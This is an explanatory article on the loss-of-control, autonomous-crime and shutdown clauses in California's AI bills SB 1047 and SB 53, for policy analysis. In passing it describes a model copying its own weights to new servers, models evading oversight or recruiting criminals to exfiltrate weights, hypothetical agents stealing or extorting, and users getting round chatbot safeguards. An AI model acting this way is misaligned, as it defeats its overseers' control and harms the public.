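# Autonomous-AI and loss-of-control clauses in California's SB 1047 and SB 53

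## The two bills and the risk of losing control of an AI model

Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) and Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) are California bills on the safety of the largest artificial intelligence models. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, carried both through the legislature. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 and signed SB 53 exactly a year later. SB 53 was the first state bill on potentially catastrophic AI risks to become law (Singer and Phillips-Robins, *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, 2025).

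Both bills cover harm people cause with AI models, such as using one to help build a biological weapon. Both also contain clauses on models that cause harm with nobody directing them, or that their developers can no longer stop.

### Misuse, misalignment and loss of control

Misuse is harm done by a person who uses an AI model as a tool, so the dangerous aim is the person's. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) gives the example of a classroom exercise at MIT, in which students set out to test whether chatbots could help people without specialist training create a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. Within an hour, the students had got around the chatbots' safeguards, and the chatbots had suggested four candidate pathogens and advised them on which DNA-synthesis companies might not screen orders.

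Misalignment is when a model pursues aims, or behaves in ways, that its developer and user did not intend. The same staff analysis gives a harmless example. Dario Amodei, now head of the AI company Anthropic, was developing a system that taught itself to play a boat-racing video game, with the goal of scoring points. It learned to drive in circles inside a harbour, ramming other boats and catching fire, because this scored more than winning the race, although nobody had asked for that or meant any harm.

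In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind use "misalignment" more narrowly, only for cases where a system knowingly acts against its developer's intent, though they use "knowingly" in a deliberately loose sense. They class other failures as mistakes, such as when an AI agent burns out a power line because it had no information that the line needed maintenance. Neither bill uses the word "misalignment", so neither depends on this distinction.

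Loss of control is a situation in which the people responsible for a model can no longer direct, correct or stop it. Misuse and misalignment can cause it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a laboratory study that shows on a small scale how it might begin. Researchers presented a model with code and weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how a model responds) as its own, and the model copied them to new servers when it had the chance. If a model did this outside a laboratory, switching off the original would leave the copy running.

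Definitions differ on how severe a situation must be to count as loss of control. In that expert review, the term means that regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), sets a lower threshold, under which people need only lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. In *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues compared these and other definitions and found no common one. They proposed a scale from deviations that are fairly easy to contain, through events that people could contain only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost, to human extinction. They also warned that without an agreed meaning, officials might raise false alarms over minor malfunctions or miss early signs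 of serious ones. This warning is relevant to SB 53, which uses the phrase "loss of control" without defining it.

Experts also disagree about how likely the severe cases are. Some find human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

A law might treat these risks differently because they call for different safeguards. For this reason, Shah and colleagues separate misuse from misalignment by who the adversary is. To prevent misuse, a developer tries to keep dangerous abilities away from bad users by training the model to refuse, vetting customers, watching for suspicious requests and guarding the weights against theft. To prevent harm from misalignment, the developer tries to supervise training well enough that the model behaves as intended. In case that fails, the developer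 also limits the model's access and monitors it closely, as it would an untrusted insider.

Loss of control can also happen earlier than misuse. Unless a model is stolen, outsiders cannot misuse it before they are given access, so a law aimed at misuse can reasonably tie its duties to the day of release. A model that evades oversight could do so on its developer's own computers months before then. The only trace might be in the company's logs, whereas the victim of a cyberattack has at least some chance of noticing it. Loss of control is also difficult to address in a statute because criminal law depends on a person's actions and state of mind, and there may be no such person when a model acts alone.

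The categories overlap. A person could order a model to escape its controls, and Shah and colleagues imagine a misaligned model recruiting a criminal to help it smuggle out its weights.

### SB 1047

Senator Scott Wiener authored SB 1047 and introduced it on 7 February 2024. In California, a bill's sponsors are the outside groups that propose and promote it. *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill* lists three for SB 1047: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action, and Encode Justice, a youth advocacy group. The Center for AI Safety, which shares its name with the first sponsor, had earlier published a statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Several hundred AI experts signed the statement, some partly because they were concerned about loss of control.

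The bill applied to "covered models". The enrolled text, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), included a model if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and that computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A cluster running at 10^20 operations a second, the capacity at which SB 1047 began to regulate computing clusters, would need about eleven and a half days at full speed to reach 10^26. Fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on new data) also produced a covered model if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the computing thresholds, but the dollar amounts would have changed only with inflation.

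SB 1047 would mainly have required developers to take reasonable care against "critical harms", chiefly mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a short list of causes. Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft and misuse, build in the ability to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm, and could not have released it if the risk was unreasonable. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026. Developers would have had 72 hours to report safety incidents to the state's Attorney General, who could have sued over violations. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or imminently threatened public safety, the penalty could have reached 10 percent of the model's training cost, or 30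 percent for a repeat violation. For a model that barely met the bill's cost threshold, the maximum for a first violation would have been $10 million.

The Senate passed SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1 on 21 May 2024, according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). The Assembly passed an amended text by 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate accepted the changes the next day by 30 to 9. Newsom vetoed the bill a month later, objecting mainly that it singled out models by size and cost and ignored how people used them.

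### SB 53

Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025. Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, which had sponsored SB 1047, also sponsored the new bill, and the Secure AI Project replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Newsom had convened a group of academics to study how the state should regulate the most advanced models, and the final bill drew on their June 2025 report.

SB 53 kept the threshold of 10^26 operations and dropped the cost test. Under the enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a general-purpose model above that threshold is a "frontier model", and the total includes later fine-tuning by the developer. Anyone who has trained or started to train one is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer whose gross revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer"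 and carries most of the duties. In October 2025, Singer and Phillips-Robins cited outside estimates that only a handful of models exceeded the computing threshold, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, but they expected other major laboratories to cross it soon.

| | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | The same, plus more than $500 million in annual revenue |
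| Basic report on each new model | Yes | Yes, with summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments |
| Reports of critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Published frontier AI framework | No | Yes |
| Summaries to the state of risks from internal use | No | Yes |

SB 53 relies on disclosure, and committee staff called it a "very light-touch approach". A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework explaining how it assesses and manages "catastrophic risk". The term means a foreseeable and material risk that one of three kinds of incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The developer chooses its own methods and thresholds but must then follow them. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), normally within 15 days. The Attorney General can seek up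 to $1 million for a violation by a large developer. SB 53 has no equivalent of SB 1047's ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk, and it requires no outside audit.

LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records a Senate vote of 37 to 0 on 28 May 2025, an Assembly vote of 59 to 7 on 12 September and a final Senate vote of 29 to 8 on 13 September. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

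Within the year, Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 had not covered an episode involving OpenAI, and that Wiener, the bill's author, considered the narrower law a mistake. On 18 September 2026 Newsom issued an executive order. According to Moses in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026), it told state agencies to draw up recommendations on mandatory independent checks, "kill switches" and wider incident reporting. The governor's office announced next steps on mandatory standards on 18 November. The order does not itself amend SB 53, so the law's clauses stand as the legislature passed them.

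### How a bill changes on its way to the governor

A California bill can change a great deal before it reaches the governor. It goes first to committees on its subject, then to a committee that weighs its cost, then to the full chamber, and the other chamber repeats the process. Legislators can amend the bill at almost any stage, and the legislature publishes each amended text as a new dated version. If the second chamber has changed the bill, the first must vote on it again. The agreed text, called the "enrolled" bill, then goes to the governor. SB 1047 went through ten amended versions between introduction and enrolment.

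Some of those changes were large. In August 2024, after talks with industry, Wiener removed a proposed regulator called the Frontier Model Division, replaced criminal penalties for perjury with civil ones, and lowered the standard expected of developers from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care", according to Tech Policy Press. The same round of changes also tightened one requirement, bringing the start of annual audits forward from 2028 to 2026, according to the successive official summaries in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024).

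SB 53 changed even more. On 9 July 2025, six weeks after the Senate had passed the bill with no votes against, Wiener announced the amendments that turned it into a disclosure law for the largest companies. The Senate vote is therefore poor evidence of what senators thought of the disclosure rules. Later amendments narrowed the bill again by raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, removing a plan for independent audits from 2030, and limiting some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm.

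Much of the evidence about who objected to what comes from committee analyses, the public reports that legislative staff write before a hearing. Each one summarises the bill and existing law, gives background and the author's case for the bill, and usually excerpts letters for and against. Staff have some freedom in what they put first. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) opens with a letter in which current and former employees of AI companies warned that loss of control of autonomous systems might end in human extinction. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), written for an April hearing, opens in drier terms, with safeguards to "prevent critical harms".

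A bill analysis describes one version of the bill, but the letters it cites may respond to an earlier version. The September 2025 analysis of SB 53 cautioned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions because the latest amendments had appeared only late the week before.

### The clauses on a model acting on its own

The relevant clauses are in five parts of the bills. Section numbers refer to California's Business and Professions Code, which now includes SB 53 and would have included SB 1047.

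| Part of the bill | Clause | Bill | Section |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm definition | Autonomous-crime clause, in "critical harm" | SB 1047 | 22602(g)(1)(C) |
| Harm definition | Autonomous-crime clause, in "catastrophic risk" | SB 53 | 22757.11(c)(1)(B) |
| Harm definition | Evasion clause, in "catastrophic risk" | SB 53 | 22757.11(c)(1)(C) |
| Incident definition | Autonomous behaviour other than at a user's request | SB 1047 | 22602(c)(1) |
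| Incident definition | Escape of model weights | SB 1047 | 22602(c)(2) |
| Incident definition | Critical failure of controls | SB 1047 | 22602(c)(3) |
| Incident definition | Loss of control causing death or bodily injury | SB 53 | 22757.11(d)(3) |
| Incident definition | Deception clause | SB 53 | 22757.11(d)(4) |
| Shutdown | Capability for a full shutdown | SB 1047 | 22603(a)(2) |
| Shutdown | Conditions for a full shutdown | SB 1047 | 22603(a)(3)(H) |
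| Shutdown | Shutdown by operators of computing clusters | SB 1047 | 22604(a)(6) |
| Shutdown | No clause | SB 53 | – |
| Testing | Testing for risk of critical harm | SB 1047 | 22603(a)(3)(C) |
| Testing | Models that modify or create other models | SB 1047 | 22603(a)(3)(E) |
| Testing | Thresholds and assessments for catastrophic risk | SB 53 | 22757.12(a)(2) |
| Internal use | Assessment before use beyond training and evaluation | SB 1047 | 22603(b)(1) |
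| Internal use | Models that circumvent oversight mechanisms | SB 53 | 22757.12(a)(10) |
| Internal use | Risk summaries sent to Cal OES | SB 53 | 22757.12(d) |

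## SB 1047's clause on crimes committed by a model with limited human oversight

SB 1047 listed four critical harms: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, autonomous crime by a model, and a catch-all for other grave harms of comparable severity. In the enrolled bill, the autonomous-crime clause covered mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, caused by an AI model acting with limited human supervision and doing something that would be a crime if a human did it. The clause helped define what developers had to test for and guard against, though it imposed no duty by itself. Small changes in its wording could therefore add whole types of model behaviour to a developer's responsibilities or remove them.

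### Possible sources of the first draft

Wiener had raised the subject in September 2023 with SB 294, an intent bill that declared what a later law should do and imposed no duties. Such a bill has little need for a precise definition of harm, so President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI is a more likely model for the clause. The order defined "dual-use foundation models" partly through examples of dangerous abilities: making it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation.

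The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), as Wiener introduced it on 7 February, lists weapons and cyberattacks in the same sequence as the executive order, but has autonomous crime where the executive order has evasion of control. The bill also adopted the executive order's computing threshold, as the Senate Judiciary Committee noted in its April 2024 analysis. This suggests that the drafters worked from the executive order, though it does not prove it.

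If they did, they changed the idea significantly, because the order's example concerns how a model behaves towards the people overseeing it, while the bill's clause concerns damage. A model that hid its activities from its developer and hurt nobody would fit the order's example but not the clause, which would cover a theft of $500 million even if the model acted openly.

### How the wording changed

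| Version | Harm needed | How the model acts | Comparison with a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduced, 7 February 2024 | At least $500 million of damage | "autonomously" | Conduct would violate the Penal Code |
| Version of 5 June | At least $500 million of damage | "autonomously" | Conduct would violate the Penal Code if the human had the "necessary mental state", and causes bodily harm, theft or harm to property |
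| Committee version, 18 June | Mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage | "autonomously" | Conduct would be a "serious or violent felony" if the human had the "requisite mental state" |
| Enrolled bill | Mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage | With "limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision" | Conduct would be a Penal Code crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence, or soliciting or aiding one, and results in death, great bodily injury, or property damage or loss |

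The 16 April version keeps the February wording of the clause, so one of the next three amendments LegiScan lists, dated 30 April, 16 May and 5 June, must have added the reference to a mental state. The "serious or violent felony" wording came from the Assembly privacy committee. Wiener accepted the committee's amendments at its hearing, according to CalMatters' transcript, and they were added to the bill on 20 June.

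The final wording arrived with the amendment of 3 July or 19 August, more likely the first. *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*, published by ASIS, an association of security professionals, gives the "limited human oversight" wording next to a quotation from the bill's official summary, in which a model "can cause or enable" critical harm. That phrase dates from June; the enrolled bill has "will cause or materially enable". *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, an unsigned explainer from around 19 August, already uses "materially enabling" when it describes developers' duties, so ASIS was probably quoting from the 3 July version. According to FastDemocracy's record, that version followed a vote in the Assembly Judiciary Committee, a natural place to rework language about criminal intent. The 19 August version followed a vote in the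 Appropriations Committee, which mainly weighs cost.

The range of crimes shrank in June and then grew again. In February, any breach of the Penal Code counted, however minor or accidental, if the damage was large enough. The June wording narrowed this sharply, perhaps by more than the committee intended, to the crimes on California's statutory lists of serious and violent felonies. Those lists include murder, robbery and arson but omit ordinary theft and fraud. A model that emptied bank accounts would therefore have fallen outside the clause however much it took, even though the 5 June text had expressly named theft. The enrolled wording restored theft to the clause.

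### What the June amendments repaired

The early drafts treated a model mainly as something people use. They regulated any "hazardous capability", meaning a model's capability "to be used to enable" a listed harm that would be significantly more difficult to cause without such a model. This condition makes sense for misuse, since a model that repeats what anyone can find online adds little danger. Wiener and the sponsors said they meant to exempt that kind of information.

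The condition worked badly for a model that acts by itself. Staff of the Assembly privacy committee wrote that the bill might not cover an autonomous robot that goes on a stabbing spree, because the model's creator could just as easily have picked up a knife. People can already commit most of the crimes a model might commit, so the exemption could have removed much of what the autonomous-crime clause was meant to cover.

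The committee replaced this condition with a much narrower exemption, for harm from information that a model outputs and that is publicly accessible anyway. The exemption no longer helps the robot's developer, because the harm came from a stabbing and not from information. Staff called the solution imperfect. They thought it gave AI developers some of the protection that websites have under Section 230, the federal law that shields them from liability for what their users post. The exemption also did not address information that was online only because another advanced model had produced it. The enrolled bill fixed this by requiring that an ordinary person could reasonably get the information from a source other than a covered model.

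Removing the old condition would not have been enough to cover the robot, because until 18 June the clause counted only damage in dollars. An attack that killed dozens of people might not have reached $500 million unless a court put a price on the deaths or relied on the catch-all. The committee added mass casualties as an alternative to the dollar threshold. One robot with a knife still might not have qualified, because the bill never specified how many casualties count as "mass".

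The committee also changed how the bill dealt with who might cause the harm, though staff did not link this change to the robot. Early drafts barred developers from starting to train a model if there was an unreasonable risk that an individual, "or the covered model itself", might use its hazardous capabilities to cause a critical harm. The matching rule on release mentioned only an individual. On a literal reading, a developer could have released a model it expected to commit crimes unprompted without breaking that rule. The committee dropped the rule about starting training and rewrote the release rule to cover harm a model causes as well as harm it enables.

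### The elements of the enrolled clause

The $500 million damage threshold would have risen with inflation from 2026. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that supported the bill, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the threshold was "remarkably high" and would be very hard to assess in preliminary testing. It asked Wiener to remove the figure for both cyberattacks and autonomous crime, but it stayed in the bill.

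The complaint about testing seems right. A developer can test whether a model will drain a dummy bank account, but how much it would steal in the real world depends on the bank's defences, the number of copies running and how soon somebody notices, all of which laboratory tests measure poorly. But the damage threshold limited the bill to catastrophes. Without it, a developer would have had to assess every petty crime an agent might commit.

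The bill defined neither "autonomously" nor "limited human oversight", the wording that replaced it. Under the earlier wording, a developer could dispute whether the model had acted for itself or had only carried out instructions. The final wording depends instead on what the people around the model were doing, which can be checked in logs and staff rosters.

SB 1047's phrase "limited human oversight" is broader than SB 53's later wording, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection records as "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". For example, if a manager approves an agent's plan in the morning and looks at the results in the evening, a court could still call that oversight limited. The list "oversight, intervention, or supervision" also leaves unclear whether SB 1047's clause covers a model that people watch closely but cannot quickly interrupt.

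California's Penal Code requires intent or criminal negligence as well as an act, and the law does not treat an AI model as a person capable of either. Taken literally, a clause about "crimes committed by a model" would therefore have covered nothing. To avoid this, the drafters wrote the clause to cover conduct by a model that would be a crime if a human had done the same thing.

The comparison only identified a kind of conduct for developers to guard against. It did not make the model guilty of anything or the developer guilty of the model's crime. Civil law has a related gap, because a company might deny responsibility for a harm by blaming its software. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) describes AB 316, a separate bill that bars defendants from arguing that AI caused the harm autonomously.

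Whether an act is a crime can depend on the person's mental state. Moving money out of somebody's account, for example, is theft if the person means to steal it but may be an innocent mistake if not. The February draft asked whether a model's act would be a crime if a human had done it, but didn't specify the human's mental state. A developer could therefore have argued that the hypothetical human, like the model, intended nothing and so committed no crime. The June drafts ruled out this argument by stipulating that the human had the necessary mental state.

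The enrolled bill dropped the stipulation and instead required that the conduct would be a crime "that requires intent, recklessness, or gross negligence". These words plainly exclude strict-liability offences, which a person can commit without any fault. It is less clear how they apply to the imaginary human, and they can be read in at least two ways.

One option is to still assume that the human had whatever state of mind the crime requires. This fits the purpose of the comparison with a human, but it counts many accidents as crimes. In Shah and colleagues' example, an agent burns out a power line by mistake. A human who did this on purpose would be guilty of vandalism, so on this reading the accident could count if the damage was large enough.

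The other way to read the clause is to look for something in the model's behaviour that corresponds to intent or recklessness, such as a plan to take the money or steps to hide the transfer. This excludes accidents, but it makes the developer's assessment depend on the disputed question of when a model's behaviour amounts to the equivalent of intent. The first reading seems closer to the drafting history, because the June versions expressly adopted it. Newsom vetoed the bill, so no court will decide which reading is correct.

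The clause covered only crimes specified in the Penal Code, and much of California's criminal law is in other codes. Criminal price-fixing is in the Business and Professions Code, for example, and much securities fraud is in the Corporations Code. AI pricing agents that colluded to overcharge customers by $1 billion might therefore have fallen outside the clause, unless a prosecutor could also describe the scheme as theft. The bill's catch-all might have covered them, although it was limited to grave harms "to public safety and security".

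The clause also covered soliciting a crime and aiding and abetting one, so it would have applied to a model that hired a person to commit arson.

A covered model, or a derivative of one, had to cause or "materially enable" the harm. The clause refers only to "an artificial intelligence model", so the model that behaved criminally did not have to be the covered model itself. If a small model far below the computing threshold committed the crime, the harm would still count if a covered model had materially enabled it.

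The enrolled bill then excluded three kinds of harm:

- harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere
- harm from a covered model combined with other software, if the covered model did not materially contribute to the software's ability to do the harm
- harm that the developer's creation, storage, use or release of the model did not cause or materially enable

According to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, judges would often look for a "but-for cause", meaning something without which the harm would not have happened. The clause also includes the word "storage", so if thieves copied a model from a badly guarded server and set it loose, its developer could not escape the clause simply by pointing out that it had never released the model.

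### Two cases with numbers

Suppose a bank gives an agent built on a covered model access to its payment system. Over a holiday weekend, the agent moves $2,000 out of each of 300,000 customers' accounts, $600 million in total, and no employee checks until Tuesday. In another case, an agent breaks into the computers of 1,200 small firms, locks their files and collects an average of $250,000 from each to unlock them. The payments total $300 million, and the attack causes no deaths.

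| Element | Agent at the bank | Agent extorting small firms |
|---|---|---|
| Damage | $600 million | $300 million |
| Human oversight | None for three days | None during the attacks |
| Crime if a human did it | Theft | Extortion |
| Mental state the crime needs | Intent | Intent |
| Result | Property loss | Property loss |
| Critical harm? | Yes | No, unless the catch-all applies |

The extortion would ordinarily be considered a large crime, and the agent's conduct meets every element of the clause except the amount of damage. The bill's catch-all probably would not cover it either, because it is limited to harms comparable in severity to the others the bill lists.

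The bill also leaves unclear how to count losses in both cases. If the bank recovered $150 million of its customers' money, the lasting loss would be $450 million, and the bill doesn't specify whether to use the figure before or after recovery. If the extorting agent hit another 1,200 firms a month later, the total would reach $600 million. A court might treat both rounds as one course of conduct. But the entry on cyberattacks includes the word "series" and the autonomous-crime clause does not, so a developer could argue that the legislature omitted it on purpose.

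If the attacks had been on power companies instead of small firms, they would have come under the cyberattack entry, which has the same thresholds and no condition about oversight. That entry covers a model "conducting" an attack as well as one giving instructions for it. The June text covered damage from any cyberattack on critical infrastructure that a model caused or enabled. ASIS and the August explainer both mention only instructions, which suggests that an amendment after June narrowed the entry and that the last amendment, on 22 August, added "conducting". If so, coverage of a model that attacked infrastructure by itself might have depended on the autonomous-crime clause for part of that summer.

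The results in the table don't depend on why the agent acted. A fraudster might have told the agent at the bank to steal the money and then left it unsupervised, which would be misuse. Or the bank might have asked the agent to raise the quarter's cash balance, and the agent might have stolen the money because that was the quickest way, which would be misalignment. In both cases, a model acts with limited oversight and does what would be theft if a human did it.

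The clause therefore covers delegated crime as well as misalignment and loss of control, so it would be a mistake to describe it as a clause about only the latter two. The fraudster in the example has not lost control of the agent, which is doing exactly what it was told. Beyond the entries on weapons and cyberattacks, the clause would have required developers to consider a much wider range of crimes in which the model itself acts, without first having to determine whose idea the crime was.

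### What developers would have had to do

Because autonomous crime was one of the critical harms, it came under the same duties as the others. Before training, the developer's safety and security protocol had to set out protections that would meet a duty to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. More specific duties applied before the developer released the model, or used it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance. Under the enrolled text in AGORA, the developer had to:

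- assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm
- record its tests and results in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests
- take reasonable care to put appropriate safeguards in place
- take reasonable care to ensure, as far as reasonably possible, that people could trace the model's actions, and any critical harm from them, back to the model

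The last of these duties is especially relevant to autonomous crime. Investigators may have only the technical record when a model acts with nobody watching, whereas they can look for the person responsible when someone commits fraud with a model's help.

"Reasonable care", the ordinary standard in negligence law, is the care a reasonable person would take in a similar situation. It replaced "reasonable assurance", which did not mean full or practical certainty under the June text but still pointed towards evidence about the model. Reasonable care concerns the developer's conduct, so a developer that took sensible precautions would have met the standard even if its model later did something terrible. A critic in SC Magazine's *Changes to controversial California AI safety bill fail to satisfy critics* asked who would evaluate the care a developer had taken. In a lawsuit by the Attorney General,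 a court would have done so after the event.

American courts sometimes explain reasonable care by comparing the cost of a precaution with the expected loss it prevents. Suppose that spending $2 million on better monitoring would cut the yearly chance of the $600 million bank theft from 1 percent to 0.1 percent. The expected loss would fall by 0.9 percent of $600 million, or $5.4 million a year. In the $300 million extortion case, the same monitoring would save $2.7 million a year, which is still more than it costs. A developer that declined to buy the monitoring would have trouble defending the decision under ordinary negligence law in either case, but only the bank theft would have come under SB 1047.

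The ban on release was stricter in form, because it applied even to a developer who had worked carefully on safeguards. A developer could not release a model, or use it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance, if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm.

Earlier drafts told developers to "refrain" from releasing a model in such cases. The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff read this as a prohibition. The Assembly privacy committee's staff consulted a dictionary and concluded that a developer might arguably comply just by trying its best not to release the model, so the committee changed the wording to "shall not". A later amendment softened the ban a little by replacing the risk that a model "can" cause critical harm with the risk that it "will". Many capable agents can steal if someone tells them to, so under the June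 wording a developer might have had to argue about whether its model was able to steal. Under the final wording, it could also point to its safeguards and to how unlikely theft was in practice.

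## SB 1047's rules on shutdown, escape and models that build other models

The ban on release would have protected the public only if developers could predict what their models were likely to do. SB 1047 also had rules for models that behaved unexpectedly. A developer would have needed a way to switch its model off, and would have had to report certain incidents in which the model acted unprompted or its weights got out. The developer would also have had to explain in advance how its tests dealt with a model that could help build other models.

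### Who had to be able to stop what

The enrolled bill, as AGORA records it, defined a "full shutdown" as stopping the training of a covered model, the model itself if a developer controlled it, and all "covered model derivatives" that a developer controlled. Derivatives included unmodified copies and copies combined with other software. Before it began training a covered model, a developer had to be able to carry out a full shutdown "promptly."

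The bill required developers to be able to shut down their models but mostly let them decide when to do so. A developer's safety and security protocol had to describe the conditions under which it would order a shutdown, and the developer had to make sure that its staff followed the protocol as written. A developer whose protocol promised to shut down any model that copied its own weights would therefore have had to do so. A developer could also have written narrower conditions, subject to its general duty of reasonable care.

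Early drafts exempted some models from the shutdown requirement. Under the February text, a developer needed the shutdown capability only until it made a "positive safety determination", a finding that it could reasonably exclude dangerous capabilities. The developer could make this finding before training, for example if it expected the model to score lower on relevant benchmarks than another model already judged safe. The Assembly privacy committee removed this exemption, by then renamed, in June 2024. Its staff found it confusing that developers had to assess a model before it existed. After the change, every covered model needed a shutdown capability.

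An amendment made after June required the developer, when shutting down a model, to take into account, "as appropriate", the risk that stopping the model or particular derivatives could disrupt critical infrastructure. Suppose a version of the model helps a utility balance its power grid, and human operators need 20 minutes to take over. The developer could stop everything else at once and the grid version 20 minutes later. But the bill set no rule for weighing the disruption against the danger of leaving the model on, so it gave the developer no guidance if the grid version was itself the one misbehaving.

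The table applies the enrolled definition to a developer that sells access to a model and has also published its weights.

| What is running | Did the developer need to be able to stop it? |
|---|---|
| The training run | Yes |
| Copies on the developer's own servers | Yes |
| The grid version, on the developer's servers | Yes, taking account of disruption to the grid |
| A copy that a business customer runs in its own cloud account | Unclear; it depends on what "controlled" means |
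| Copies that strangers have downloaded | No |
| A copy that the model has made of itself on somebody else's server | Probably not |

The last row is awkward for a rule meant for emergencies. The shutdown duty covered only machines the developer "controlled", a word the bill didn't define. A developer may have no practical control over a model that has escaped, so the copy most in need of stopping could fall outside the duty. A court might have read "controlled" to mean a legal right of control, but that reading wouldn't help anyone find the copy.

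The enrolled bill also seems to contain a drafting error. It counts a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this excludes most of the tuned versions a company runs. A court would probably have included them anyway, either as copies "combined with other software" or as covered models in their own right.

Operators of large computing clusters also had a shutdown duty. When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator had to be able to cut off the resources training or running models under that customer's control. The operator could then stop a model if its developer would not. The February draft had tied this capability to "an emergency", but the enrolled bill dropped that condition and didn't say when an operator should use the capability or on whose orders. A first violation would have cost the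 operator at most $50,000.

### The open-source objection

Some developers publish their models' weights so that anyone can download, change and run them. The developer can't then switch off those copies. The February draft defined a full shutdown as stopping "all copies and derivative models" on computers in the "custody, control, or possession of a person", without specifying which person. The most natural reading was that it meant the developer, but people who published models had reason to worry that it meant anyone who had downloaded one.

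By 5 June the definition named the original developer and operators of computing clusters. It also excluded models obtained under a licence that was neither granted at the licensor's discretion nor negotiated separately. This roughly describes a standard open-source licence, which anybody can accept. In a letter that the Assembly privacy committee's staff quoted, the California Chamber of Commerce called the exclusion hard to interpret and "altogether insufficient". It also complained that developers might be liable for uses of their models that they could not control.

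The committee then rewrote the definition so that derivatives counted only if a developer controlled them. Committee staff explained that a developer could build the shutdown capability into the hardware that trains or runs a model rather than the model itself. They wrote that the open-source community could "rest easy" because downloaded models would not contain "an immutable kill switch".

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford AI researcher who later co-led Newsom's working group on frontier models, came out against the bill after the June amendment and argued that the kill switch would destroy open-source AI. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) examined whether Li had misrepresented the text and found the answer ambiguous. The June definition of shutdown covered derivatives "controlled by a developer", but it also covered "a covered model" without that limit. The bill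 counted unmodified copies as derivatives, which suggests that downloaded copies outside the developer's control were exempt, but the wording left this uncertain. The bill's final amendments added "controlled by a developer" to the covered model as well.

Brookings also says the versions before June unambiguously required developer control. This seems to overstate the clarity of the February draft, which referred only to "a person".

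The final wording resolved the complaint about kill switches but not the chamber's complaint about liability. A developer who cannot recall a model has more reason to make sure it is safe before publishing the weights. According to Brookings, determined people could remove the safeguards from the leading open models of the time in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A jury might therefore have found that publishing a dangerous model's weights was not reasonable care, even if the developer had trained the model to refuse harmful requests. Brookings notes that ordinary negligence law might have led to the same result without SB 1047. Critics had a reasonable case that the bill would discourage the open release of the most capable models, though some were still wrongly saying in September that it required a switch in every downloaded copy.

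### Which incidents a developer had to report

SB 1047 defined an artificial intelligence safety incident as one that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm occurring by means of" any of four kinds of event. One was unauthorised use of a model to cause or materially enable critical harm, which is misuse. The others could happen without a human wrongdoer:

- a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user"
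- "escape" of the model weights, in a list that also included theft and accidental release
- "critical failure of technical or administrative controls", including controls on who could modify the model

The 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident ran from when the developer learned of it, or learned enough to reasonably believe it had happened.

The bill's definition of a reportable event gained its risk condition in stages. Under the February version, any escape of a covered model's weights was reportable, whether or not it endangered anyone, but autonomous behaviour was reportable only if it was a "sustained sequence of unsafe behavior". The 16 April version added a test of whether the behaviour materially increased the risk of somebody using a hazardous capability. In June the Assembly privacy committee put a condition about the risk of critical harm at the head of the definition, so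 that it applied to every kind of event. This narrowed the duty to report escapes. Autonomous behaviour no longer had to be sustained or unsafe to be reportable, but it had to increase that risk.

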